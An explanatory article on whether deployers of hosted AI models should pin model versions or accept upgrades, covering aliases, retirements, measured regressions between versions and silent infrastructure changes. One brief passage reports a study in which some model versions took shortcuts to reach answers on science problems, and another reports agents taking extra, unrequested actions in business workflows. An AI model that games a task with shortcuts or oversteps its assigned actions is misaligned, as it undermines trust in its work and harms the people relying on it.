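# Mandatory upgrades versus version pinning for deployed AI models

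## What is a pinned model version, and who decides when it changes?

The company that makes a large AI model, and usually runs it for others, is the model's *provider*. An organisation that uses the model in its own product or operations is a *deployer*. Providers release new versions every few months and withdraw old ones. A deployer can switch to each new version as it appears or keep using the version it tested, a practice software engineers call *pinning*. The choice matters to outsiders too, because an upgrade can remove a dangerous flaw but can also break something that customers rely on.

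### The path of one request

Suppose a customer tells the claims assistant on an insurer's website that a neighbour's tree has fallen on their garage, attaches a photograph and asks whether the policy covers it. The insurer's software does not contain the model, so it sends a request to the model provider's API, an interface that lets one program call another. The request contains the customer's message, the photograph, the relevant pages of the policy, a few settings, the name of a model, and a *system prompt*, which holds standing instructions such as "never promise a payout".

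On the provider's side, the request passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the model. A router decides which machines will handle it. Safety classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests, may block it or send it elsewhere. Other code turns the photograph into numbers, and default values fill in any setting the insurer left blank. The request then reaches the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model itself. The model uses them to compute a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Sampling software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answer then goes back to the insurer's code, which may show it to the customer or copy a figure from it into a claims file.

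The *surrounding layers* are everything around the weights, and they also shape what the customer reads. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that the model's default thinking effort went from high to medium, so an insurer that had never set the value got less reasoning per answer along with its new weights. In September 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures, and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. That fix could affect the answer about the garage photograph as much as a new model would.

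### Names that move and names that stay

The insurer selects the weights with one short piece of text, the model name in its code. Here are two ways to ask for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the provider Anthropic:

```
model="claude-sonnet-4-5"
model="claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929"
```

The longer name identifies a *snapshot*, a fixed release of the model. The shorter one is an *alias*, a general name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. If an insurer uses the alias, Anthropic can change the model behind it without any change to the insurer's code. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that it typically moved its aliases within a week of a new snapshot's release, and recommended specific versions for production. If the insurer uses the dated name, it keeps the same weights until it changes the name in its code or until the model's *retirement*, when the model stops answering requests.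 The insurer then has to keep track of the retirement date.

A date in a model's name used to be a good clue to whether the name was a fixed snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names from the Claude 4.6 generation on carry no date, yet `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot and any updated version ships under a new name. At OpenAI, `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, while `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT's paying users have. OpenAI changed the model behind `chat-latest` on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot or alias for that model, `gpt-6-astra`. A deployer that uses this name has chosen the most stable option available, but still relies on OpenAI to give any successor a different name.

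Google gives a weaker assurance about its model names. For production it recommends a specific "stable" model, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, and says that stable models "usually don't change". The alias `gemini-flash-latest` moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. On 8 October 2026, however, Google deprecated `gemini-3.5-flash` and `gemini-3.7-flash` (announced that it would retire them) and began routing requests for them to Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on general release for eight weeks. A pinned name therefore guarantees only what the provider has promised, so a deployer has to read each provider's terms.

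Many developers do not pin model versions. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, ran a code scanner over 692 open-source projects that call language models and found unpinned names in 381 of them, or 55%. An earlier paper by the same group, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), found them in 36% of 200 projects. This is weak evidence of a trend, since the later sample also included less popular projects. When annotators checked a sample of files by hand, 13 of the scanner's 97 alarms about unpinned names were false. Open-source projects may also depend far less on stable answers than an insurer does.

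### Who can change what

The provider has the most power over when a model changes. It can publish a new snapshot, repoint an alias and retire an old version. It can also change the software around the model without changing the weights. Anthropic commits not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but it reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and it acknowledges that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. A change in behaviour that reaches deployers without warning is called a *silent update*, and it can happen even when the weights are pinned.

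Many deployers buy access through a cloud company, whose decisions also affect when a version changes. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several makers, sells the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot as `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0`, and Amazon sets its end date there. End dates on Bedrock may differ from those the model's maker publishes, and only Amazon's dates apply to Bedrock customers, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. An insurer that uses Bedrock but follows Anthropic's announcements could plan around the wrong date.

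An alias can also refer to different models on different platforms, so two teams in one company could type the same command and get different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, accepts short names such as `sonnet`. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, `sonnet` selects Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own API, Sonnet 4.6 on the Claude Platform on AWS, and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

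Microsoft moves the decision out of the code altogether. A customer of its Foundry service sets up a *deployment*, the program calls that deployment by name, and a setting on the deployment governs upgrades. Microsoft calls the setting `versionUpgradeOption` and gives it three values:

- `NoAutoUpgrade` keeps the current version until the customer changes it. If the customer has done nothing by the retirement date, the deployment stops working.
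- `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` moves the deployment whenever Microsoft adopts a new default version.
- `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` holds the old version to the end and then moves.

A developer at the insurer can't tell from the claims assistant's code which of these applies, so someone has to check the portal.

The deployer controls the model name or deployment setting, the system prompt, and any settings the provider exposes. It also decides when to switch versions, as long as the old one still runs. The deployer's own edits count as changes too, since rewriting the instruction about payouts can alter the assistant's answers as much as an upgrade might.

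End users usually have little say over the model version. The customer with the damaged garage cannot see which model replied. Employees who use an AI tool directly have more control. A Claude Code user, for example, can switch models mid-session, though administrators can limit the list. But choosing a model doesn't always pin its version. An administrator who allows `claude-fable-5` has also allowed Fable 5.1, because the tool matches the entry as a prefix. If a user connected directly to Anthropic had saved `claude-fable-5` as a personal preference, Claude Code version 2.1.257 replaced it with `fable`, a moving alias that now leads to Fable 5.1. The update did not change settings that administrators manage centrally.

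### Running the weights yourself

All of this assumes that someone else operates the model. Some makers, such as Meta with its Llama models, publish their weights, so a deployer can download the file and run it on its own machines. Microsoft, which also rents out Llama, retired the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on its service and recommended Llama 3.3 as the successor. Customers who rented the old versions had to switch. An insurer with its own copy of the file would have been unaffected, and could run it for as long as it had suitable machines.

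Downloading a model does not by itself fix its version. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues point out that Hugging Face, a site that distributes model files, and Ollama, a program that fetches and runs them, both accept moving names as well as fixed ones. If the insurer's servers fetch the model again at every restart under a moving name, they can receive an upgrade that nobody at the insurer chose. The insurer can prevent this by naming the exact revision and keeping a copy.

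If the insurer hosts the model itself, it can also freeze the filters, defaults and serving software along with the weights, which customers of a shared hosted service cannot do. But it must then run the machines, write the filters, and find and repair faults that a provider would otherwise handle in the background. Self-hosting is not possible with Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, because their makers sell access and keep the weights. As a middle option, OpenAI's *Deprecations* raises the possibility that some developers may buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

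### Required, permitted or forbidden

Three policies are possible when a new version comes out.

- The upgrade is *required*. A law or a contract can demand it. More often the provider brings it about by withdrawing the old version. OpenAI, for example, will shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December 2026, six months after it told developers, and recommends `gpt-5.6-sol` as the replacement.
- The upgrade is *permitted*. The deployer chooses when to move, or whether to move at all. Pinning in the ordinary sense belongs here, and on a hosted model it lasts only until retirement.
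- The upgrade is *forbidden* until someone approves it again. A regulator that has approved a product with one particular model inside might insist on this.

Different parties can impose conflicting policies on the same product. Suppose a regulator had approved the claims assistant with one snapshot and forbidden any change, and the provider then retired that snapshot. The outcome would depend on how the service handles requests for the retired name. On Microsoft's service, with automatic upgrades off, requests return errors. Google warns that on Google Cloud a retired name typically produces a "not found" error. On the Gemini API, as in October 2026, a newer model answers in the old one's place.

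An error takes the assistant offline but keeps the insurer in compliance with its regulatory approval. Rerouting keeps the assistant running, but on a model that nobody at the insurer has tested and the regulator has not approved. For a product under a strict freeze, the error is better because someone will notice it. A business that doesn't need regulatory approval might well prefer rerouting.

Even when a hosted model is frozen, the insurer can promise its regulator the same snapshot but not the same safety classifiers or sampling logic, because the provider controls those.

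### Why a model upgrade is not a library upgrade

Software teams have long experience of pinning and upgrading libraries, the packages of other people's code that almost every program depends on. Microsoft advises its customers to handle a model upgrade as they would a new database engine or security library, with an explicit owner for each model, a record of retirement dates and a tested fallback. This is a sensible way to organise upgrades, but because of how models work, it is harder to find out whether a new version is good enough than it is for a library.

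One reason is that outputs vary from run to run. Unlike a library function that adds two numbers, a language model draws its words from probabilities, so the same question about the fallen tree can get differently worded answers, and occasionally a different verdict. Deployers used to reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, which controls how far the sampling departs from the most likely words. Some newer models no longer offer it. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* tells developers to remove temperature and the related settings from all requests, and GPT-6 Astra does not support custom values either. If the old model handles 190 of 200 test claims correctly and the new one 186, run-to-run variation alone could explain the difference.

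A hosted model also has no full specification to test against. A library's documentation sets out what each function should return, and a change that breaks the description counts as a fault. For a hosted model, the firm commitments cover the format of requests and replies but not what the replies contain. OpenAI classes changes in model behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible, and gives the move from `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as an example where the same messages could work differently. By that standard, a new snapshot that interprets an exclusion clause more strictly is not a breaking change. The insurer has to write its own definition of a correct answer, and no list of examples will cover every claim customers submit.

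The last difficulty is that one training run changes many behaviours at once. The maintainers of a software library can repair a single function without touching the rest, and anyone can read the lines that changed, but nobody can tell which behaviours differ by comparing two sets of model weights. A deployer also can't take a new model's better reading of policy documents and decline its other changes. Gemini 3.6 Flash combined better planning with lower token use and, in response to complaints from developers, less wordy answers. If the insurer's claims handlers had come to depend on the long explanations, the shorter answers would be a *regression* for them, something the old version did correctly and the new one does worse.

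## What breaks when a deployer moves to a newer model?

An upgrade can cause obvious failures or ones that are hard to notice. If the new model rejects a setting in the insurer's requests, the claims assistant stops working within minutes and a developer fixes the code. If the new model misreads an exclusion clause in one claim out of fifty, the assistant keeps running, and the insurer may not find out until a customer complains. Newer models usually score higher on average, but they can still cause either problem.

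### Requests that the new model rejects

Anthropic's removal of the temperature setting shows how a loud break can happen in stages. Anthropic also removed two related settings, `top_p` and `top_k`, which limit the words the model can choose from. Starting with Sonnet 4.5, it stopped accepting `temperature` and `top_p` in the same request. From Claude 4.7 on, setting any of the three to a non-default value returned an error. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 (a version of the interface, not the model) removed all three for every model. Anthropic advises developers to steer the model through the prompt instead, but an insurer that kept the temperature low to get consistent answers has no exact substitute.

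The change affected at least one large software maker. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, kept sending `temperature` to Opus 4.7 through Amazon Bedrock after the model had stopped accepting it, and the requests failed. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor said the bug was on its side and gave no date for a fix.

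The effect of an upgrade also depends on where the deployer buys access. OpenRouter, which resells many makers' models, ignores the removed settings for Opus 4.7 and still returns an answer. An insurer that buys through OpenRouter would see no error, but its answers might start to vary more, with nothing in the logs to explain why.

Other parts of a request can break at the same time. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, lists several problems caused by changing only the model name. The old way of setting a thinking budget returns an error, and the API no longer shows the model's reasoning unless the request asks for it. The new model also splits text differently into tokens, the units that providers bill for. The same input can use up to 1.35 times as many tokens, so the bill can rise even if the price per token stays the same.

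Even an upgrade that the provider describes as simple may need code changes. Anthropic's *Migration guide* calls Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8, then lists two breaking changes and notes that Opus 5 lacks the web fetch tool. Developers can read such a list in advance, but no provider publishes a list of the questions its new model will get wrong.

### The same 900 questions, fifty times each

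Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tried to measure those changes in answers. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026 they sent the same 900 test items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name in the request. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that set exact constraints on the answer. They sent each item to each model 50 times, which gives a fair estimate of how often the model gets it right.

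To illustrate how they decided whether an item had really changed, suppose the old model satisfies a prompt in 45 of 50 tries and the new model in 30.

1. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models were equally good at the prompt. Here it is about one in a thousand.
2. Among hundreds of items, some will look uneven by luck. Xu and Wu therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the test so that about 5% at most of the items it flags should be false alarms.
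3. The change must also be at least 20 percentage points, or ten answers out of 50. The invented prompt fell by 30 points, so it counts as reliably worse. A fall from 50 correct answers to 42 would probably be real, but at 16 points it is too small to count.
4. The remaining items go into two groups. An item is "practically equivalent" if the whole 95% confidence interval for its change lies within 20 points of zero, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

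They then tested the procedure. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from the two models, randomly reassigned them as "old" and "new", and repeated the whole classification. Shuffling removes any real difference between versions, so any change the procedure reported would be a false alarm. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and the procedure reported no reliable change at all in at least 95% of the shuffles.

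| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
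| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The third row shows the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on the 300 instruction prompts. The average rose by 1.9 points, and a deployer who looked only at that figure would approve the upgrade. But GPT-5.5 did reliably better on only 34 prompts and reliably worse on 25. Results on another 167 were practically the same, and 74 were too close to call. If the insurer's product relied on prompts like those 25, the upgrade would have harmed it.

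In every row, some items improved and others got worse. Even in the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. The result also depends on which model the deployer is leaving. On mathematics, a deployer that moved to Sol from GPT-5.5 lost 4.1 points, while one that had skipped GPT-5.5 gained 3.2.

Xu and Wu also simulated running each test only once by picking one of the 50 answers at random. Across the nine comparisons, these single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions, missing more than half of them. They also went from right to wrong in 88 other cases, so about half of the apparent regressions were not reliable ones.

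These rates are probably higher than a deployer would find on routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that the models got neither always right nor always wrong. They rejected well-known tests, such as GPQA Diamond, that had too few such items. A deployer can therefore learn little from the table about tasks that every version handles perfectly. Xu and Wu also studied only OpenAI's models, all at medium reasoning effort.

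### Right content, wrong format

Most of the 3.9-point drop in instruction following from GPT-5.5 to Sol concerns formatting. The official checker for these prompts marks each answer twice. Strict marking applies the constraints to the answer exactly as the model wrote it, while loose marking first removes some surface formatting by fixed rules and then applies the same constraints. Under loose marking, Sol's average was only 0.04 points below GPT-5.5's.

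Each model gave 15,000 answers to these prompts. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the number of answers that passed the strict check fell by 585, from 9,696 to 9,111. The number that failed only because of their format rose by 581, from 771 to 1,352, and the number that were wrong regardless of format rose by six. Sol met the substance of the prompts about as often as GPT-5.5 did, but more of its answers failed because of their format.

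Two teams at the same company could disagree about whether a formatting change is a regression, because that depends on how the answer is used. An insurer's customer will not care if a correct reply arrives with a stray heading, but a similar change could break the insurer's software. Suppose a program asks the model for a payout estimate, expects a bare number and copies it into the claims file. If the new model writes "Estimated payout:" before the number, the program may crash or store nothing, even though the estimate is right.

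A similar dispute surrounded the first widely read study of changing models, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of their 2023 paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from about 98% to 2%, but every number in the test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime". The test therefore showed that GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but could not show whether the model had ever been able to tell primes from other numbers. A later version of the paper added composite numbers and reported a fall from 84% to 51%, the study's best-known result, which Cacioli (2026) repeats in *Beyond the Mean*.

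Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the paper's code test, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou counted a program as a failure if it did not run without edits. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to surround its code with the marks that chat windows use to format code, and those marks alone could stop a program from running. The objection is fair if the test is meant to measure the model's ability, but a product that ran the model's code directly still broke, just as a product with a strict parser would have with Sol.

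### A grader that changes its mind

Many companies now use models to grade things, such as search results or other models' answers. If the grader changes, this year's scores are no longer comparable with last year's. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how upgrades affect such graders. Each model graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with those of human assessors. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, testing successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama.

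After an upgrade from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 22.6% of all query–passage pairs went from a correct grade to an incorrect one. Qwen 2.5 had graded about 59% of pairs correctly, so the upgrade lost more than a third of its correct grades. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of pairs from correct to incorrect, while moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, which were released close together, did so for only 2.3%.

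These figures come from a short prompt that asks for the grade directly. A longer prompt, which first has the model answer a set of questions about each passage, reduced the loss between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini to 11.5%. On the 2019 half of the data, that upgrade cut agreement with the human graders from 56% to 36% under the short prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% under the long one. For the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, however, the longer prompt raised the regression rate from 4.8% to 11.5%. So a deployer cannot tell from results on someone else's prompt how an upgrade will affect results on its own.

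Returning to an older model can break more correct answers than upgrading did. When Yu and colleagues moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 6.7% of pairs went from right to wrong. When they moved back, 21.8% did. The first figure counts the pairs that only the old model gets right, and the second counts those that only the new model gets right, so the difference between them equals the upgrade's gain in accuracy, about 15 points. If an upgrade raises accuracy on a task, undoing it therefore always loses more correct answers than the upgrade did. If the upgrade lowers accuracy, as it did for Qwen, going back loses fewer. This matters to a deployer that hopes to save money on an older, discounted model, or that plans to return to the old version if anything goes wrong.

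The researchers also asked why the newer Gemini Flash models misgraded cases that older ones had graded correctly. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash both models' written reasoning for thousands of such cases, asked it to identify the fault, and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. With the short prompt, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail, in 31% of cases. With the long prompt, the newer model marked slightly relevant passages as wholly irrelevant in a third of cases. In another 18%, it reasoned correctly but gave a score that contradicted that reasoning. These percentages are rough because the model that diagnosed the faults belongs to the family under study.

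### Agents that do too much

An AI agent acts on other systems as well as writing text, so a regression can leave a wrong record in a database. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it promised "stronger agent performance, lower costs, with minimal changes to the underlying harness". The harness is the software that gives an agent its tools and runs it step by step. Toloka, which sells AI training data and evaluations, tested that kind of upgrade in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. The company ran agents five times on each of 711 simulated business workflows, in areas such as airline support, logistics and payroll. Each agent had to leave a database in exactly the state that an expert had specified.

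Two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, did worse than GPT-5.5 in all four comparisons. At medium reasoning effort, the success rate was 65.7% for GPT-5.5, 62.0% for Sol and 57.0% for Terra. At a higher effort setting, Sol scored 4.0 points lower than GPT-5.5 and Terra 6.7 points lower. Yet Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight public agent tests that Toloka looked at. Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the hardest tasks, and its largest losses were on tasks that other models usually completed.

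Toloka examined 123 cases in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in at least four of five tries and GPT-5.6 in at most one. In about 40 of them, GPT-5.6 did something extra, such as opening a duplicate ticket or closing a case that should have stayed open. In about 30, it changed the right record but wrote the wrong value. It almost always found the information it needed. In one travel case, a guest paid $697, of which $35 was not refundable. The model calculated the correct refund of $662 but then refunded $697.

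Toloka's evidence has limits. The benchmark is private, the company sells evaluations, and a Claude model read the failed cases. Toloka collected the GPT-5.5 results in April and May and the GPT-5.6 results in July, and it says it cannot rule out a hidden change in OpenAI's serving software between those dates. The statistics support a fall on tasks like these 711. They are weaker evidence of a fall in other lines of business, because with only six business areas in the test, chance could explain the direction of Sol's fall at medium effort. But the test does not mark down new models in general, since all eleven of the other upgrades Toloka ran through the same tasks, from seven makers, scored higher than the previous version.

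Other agent tests from 2026 also gave mixed results. On the 120 tasks of *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), run with the same harness, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 25.3% of the work in the first trial and Gemini 3.8 Flash 21.2%, although the newer model used far more tokens. In *AutoLab* (2026), a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, three of four upgrades brought modest gains and the fourth, from Qwen 3.5 Plus to 3.6 Plus, brought a loss. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) checked whether models took shortcuts to the answers of science problems. Successive GPT and Gemini Pro versions scored higher and took fewer shortcuts. Claude Opus improved in the same way up to version 4.7, but 4.8 scored lower and took more shortcuts.

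*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) gives a clearer case for upgrading. Its agents had to make neuroscience data sets usable for new work, and moving from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 significantly improved how they did this. Final outcomes also tended to improve, but most of those gains were too noisy to be significant.

### Why a better average still leaves losses

An average score can rise despite large losses if the gains are larger. The losses occur because training changes many behaviours at once, making some of them worse.

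Cacioli examined which questions newer models answer less accurately, using two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. The average score rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Most questions showed no reliable change, largely because the models always got them right or always got them wrong. Among the questions where a change could show up, Llama improved on 34% and got worse on 28%, while Qwen improved on 47% and got worse on 39%.

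Part of the explanation is that scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Of the 187 Llama questions that the old model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, the new model did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Of the 454 that the old model had mostly got wrong, the new model did better on 163 and worse on none. Some of this is a measurement artefact, since a question with an unusually high score in one set of ten tries will tend to score lower in the next.

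That pattern hurts deployers, whose tasks tend to sit at the top of the scale. An insurer, for example, builds its claims assistant around what the current model does well, dropping features that never worked and rewriting prompts until the rest do. A new model can only gain on questions the old model failed, and a benchmark contains far more of these than the insurer's product does. An upgrade that scores higher on the benchmark can therefore do worse on the insurer's tasks, even if both cover the same subjects.

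Training also shifts performance by subject, a pattern the ceiling alone would not produce. Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology and lost in physics, while Qwen 3 lost in law and gained in the other three. A legal publisher and an engineering firm that both upgraded because of the average score would have had very different results. Cacioli's evidence of real losses is stronger for Llama than for Qwen, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many worsened questions as Qwen had.

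### Training a new model to agree with the old one

If regressions come from training, a model maker could try to train them away. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) tried this at Apple on small open models. They counted *negative flips*, items that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On a test of everyday language understanding, Llama 1 scored 72.7% and Llama 2 scored 72.9%, yet 10.3% of the items were negative flips.

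Their method applies to a common arrangement in which a company takes a general base model and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for its own task. When a new base model comes out, the company has to train a new adapter. MUSCLE adds one more round of training to that new adapter. The round works through example texts token by token and compares the model's prediction at each point with the correct next token:

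```
if the prediction is right:  pull the model towards the new version
if the prediction is wrong:  pull the model towards the old version
```

"Pull towards" means reducing the distance between the two models' probabilities for the next token, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match. The rule keeps the new version's strengths and relies on the old version where the new training falls short. It also applies where both versions are wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that a familiar mistake is then better than a new one, since users have learned to work around it.

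In the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the extra training removed about 40% of the negative flips on the language test and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The researchers think the accuracy gain came from combining knowledge from the two versions. The method worked best where the two versions were about equally good. In the move from Microsoft's Phi 1 to the far stronger Phi 1.5, it removed 1% to 5% of the flips on two multiple-choice tests. Phi 1 had scored only 3% on school mathematics, so it offered few correct answers to learn from, and the method lowered the new model's accuracy there by three points.

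A deployer of a hosted model can't use MUSCLE, because the training requires the weights of both versions. Both versions must also tokenize text the same way, which ruled out using MUSCLE for the upgrade from Llama 2 to Llama 3. A provider could apply the idea to its own releases, but it would have to choose whose tasks to protect, and it can't see most of them.

Another approach leaves the new model unchanged and tries to spot risky requests as they arrive. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of a negative flip in six upgrades of open models. In one example, the models were asked which animal on Earth is the loudest. Qwen 2.5 correctly answered "blue whale", and Qwen 3 answered "howler monkey".

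No single signal predicted flips well on every kind of task. On multiple-choice questions, flips tended to occur where the old model was already unsure, but on programming tasks the old model's confidence predicted them little better than a coin toss. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple choice and simple arithmetic. For harder mathematics and code, a better predictor was how much the two versions disagreed about the wording of the new answer.

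Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one trial, on code written by Google's Gemma models, this caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two others, it caught flips but gave no clear net gain, because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. The approach also requires internal signals that hosted models do not expose, and an old version that is still available.

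## Can a model change while its version name stays the same?

An insurer that finds a new version worse can stay on the old snapshot until the provider retires it. The weights stay the same, but the claims assistant's answers can still change because the provider can alter the systems around the weights.

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that "the model file never changes" and that the company saw nowhere for drift to happen, because tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same file and ran the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). In September 2025 and again in April 2026, Anthropic had to explain several weeks of worse answers from Claude, though new weights were not the cause either time.

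### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code runs between the user and the model. It adds a system prompt to each request, fills in settings and controls how much of the earlier conversation to send. In spring 2026, users reported that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes to the product caused the decline.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's own tests also found medium effort much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic announced the change in a message in the product, and users could switch back. Most kept the default, and many complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

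Claude Code normally resends the model's earlier reasoning with each request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to drop the old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. A bug made the program drop it again on every later turn. Claude lost the record of why it was doing things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

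On 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make the model less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Coding quality fell, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and seen no regressions. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and deleted lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A deployer testing the same prompt on 200 sample claims could not have distinguished a drop of that size from chance.

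The history bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the tool. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The three changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked at first like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the public version, to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, and to use *staged rollouts*, which give an update to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing breaks.

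Anthropic said that its API was not affected, so an insurer that called Opus 4.6 directly, with its own system prompt and an explicit effort setting, would have noticed nothing. People who used the finished product, however, could keep the same model selected and still get worse results. The changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so companies whose products relied on it were exposed too.

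The system prompt can also change without the company's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 when the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

### Faults on the servers

Direct API customers also had problems in August and September 2025, when three bugs in Anthropic's serving software overlapped. Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and that each type needs its own optimisations.

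From 5 August, one bug misrouted about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer input limit. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its machines sent more traffic to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, they received 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The share of users affected was higher than these percentages. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The router tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while most saw nothing wrong. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%.

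The other two bugs affected how the servers turned the model's probabilities into text, so users could get the wrong word even when the weights had computed the right probabilities. InfoQ (2025) reports that a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Some of those answers contained stray foreign characters. For almost two weeks, a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, also disrupted the step that picks the most probable next tokens for Haiku 3.5.

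Pinning did not protect against these faults, since an insurer that asked for Sonnet 4 by its full dated name used the same routers and servers as everyone else. In The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admits that its internal checks missed the faults for too long. Some users suspected the company of lowering quality at busy times to save money, but Willison (2025) quotes its statement that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

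Two academic papers report smaller shifts under an unchanged name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how a Claude 4.6 model answers moral questions, using a name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. When the researchers repeated part of the work, one component of the bias had halved and a related one had not changed. The model's use of extra reasoning had also changed. In June it reasoned before answering in 59% of tries. When the researchers later tried to restore that behaviour, it reasoned every time, but produced only about 80% as much reasoning as before, even at maximum effort. They conclude that pinning a model's weights does not pin its behaviour.

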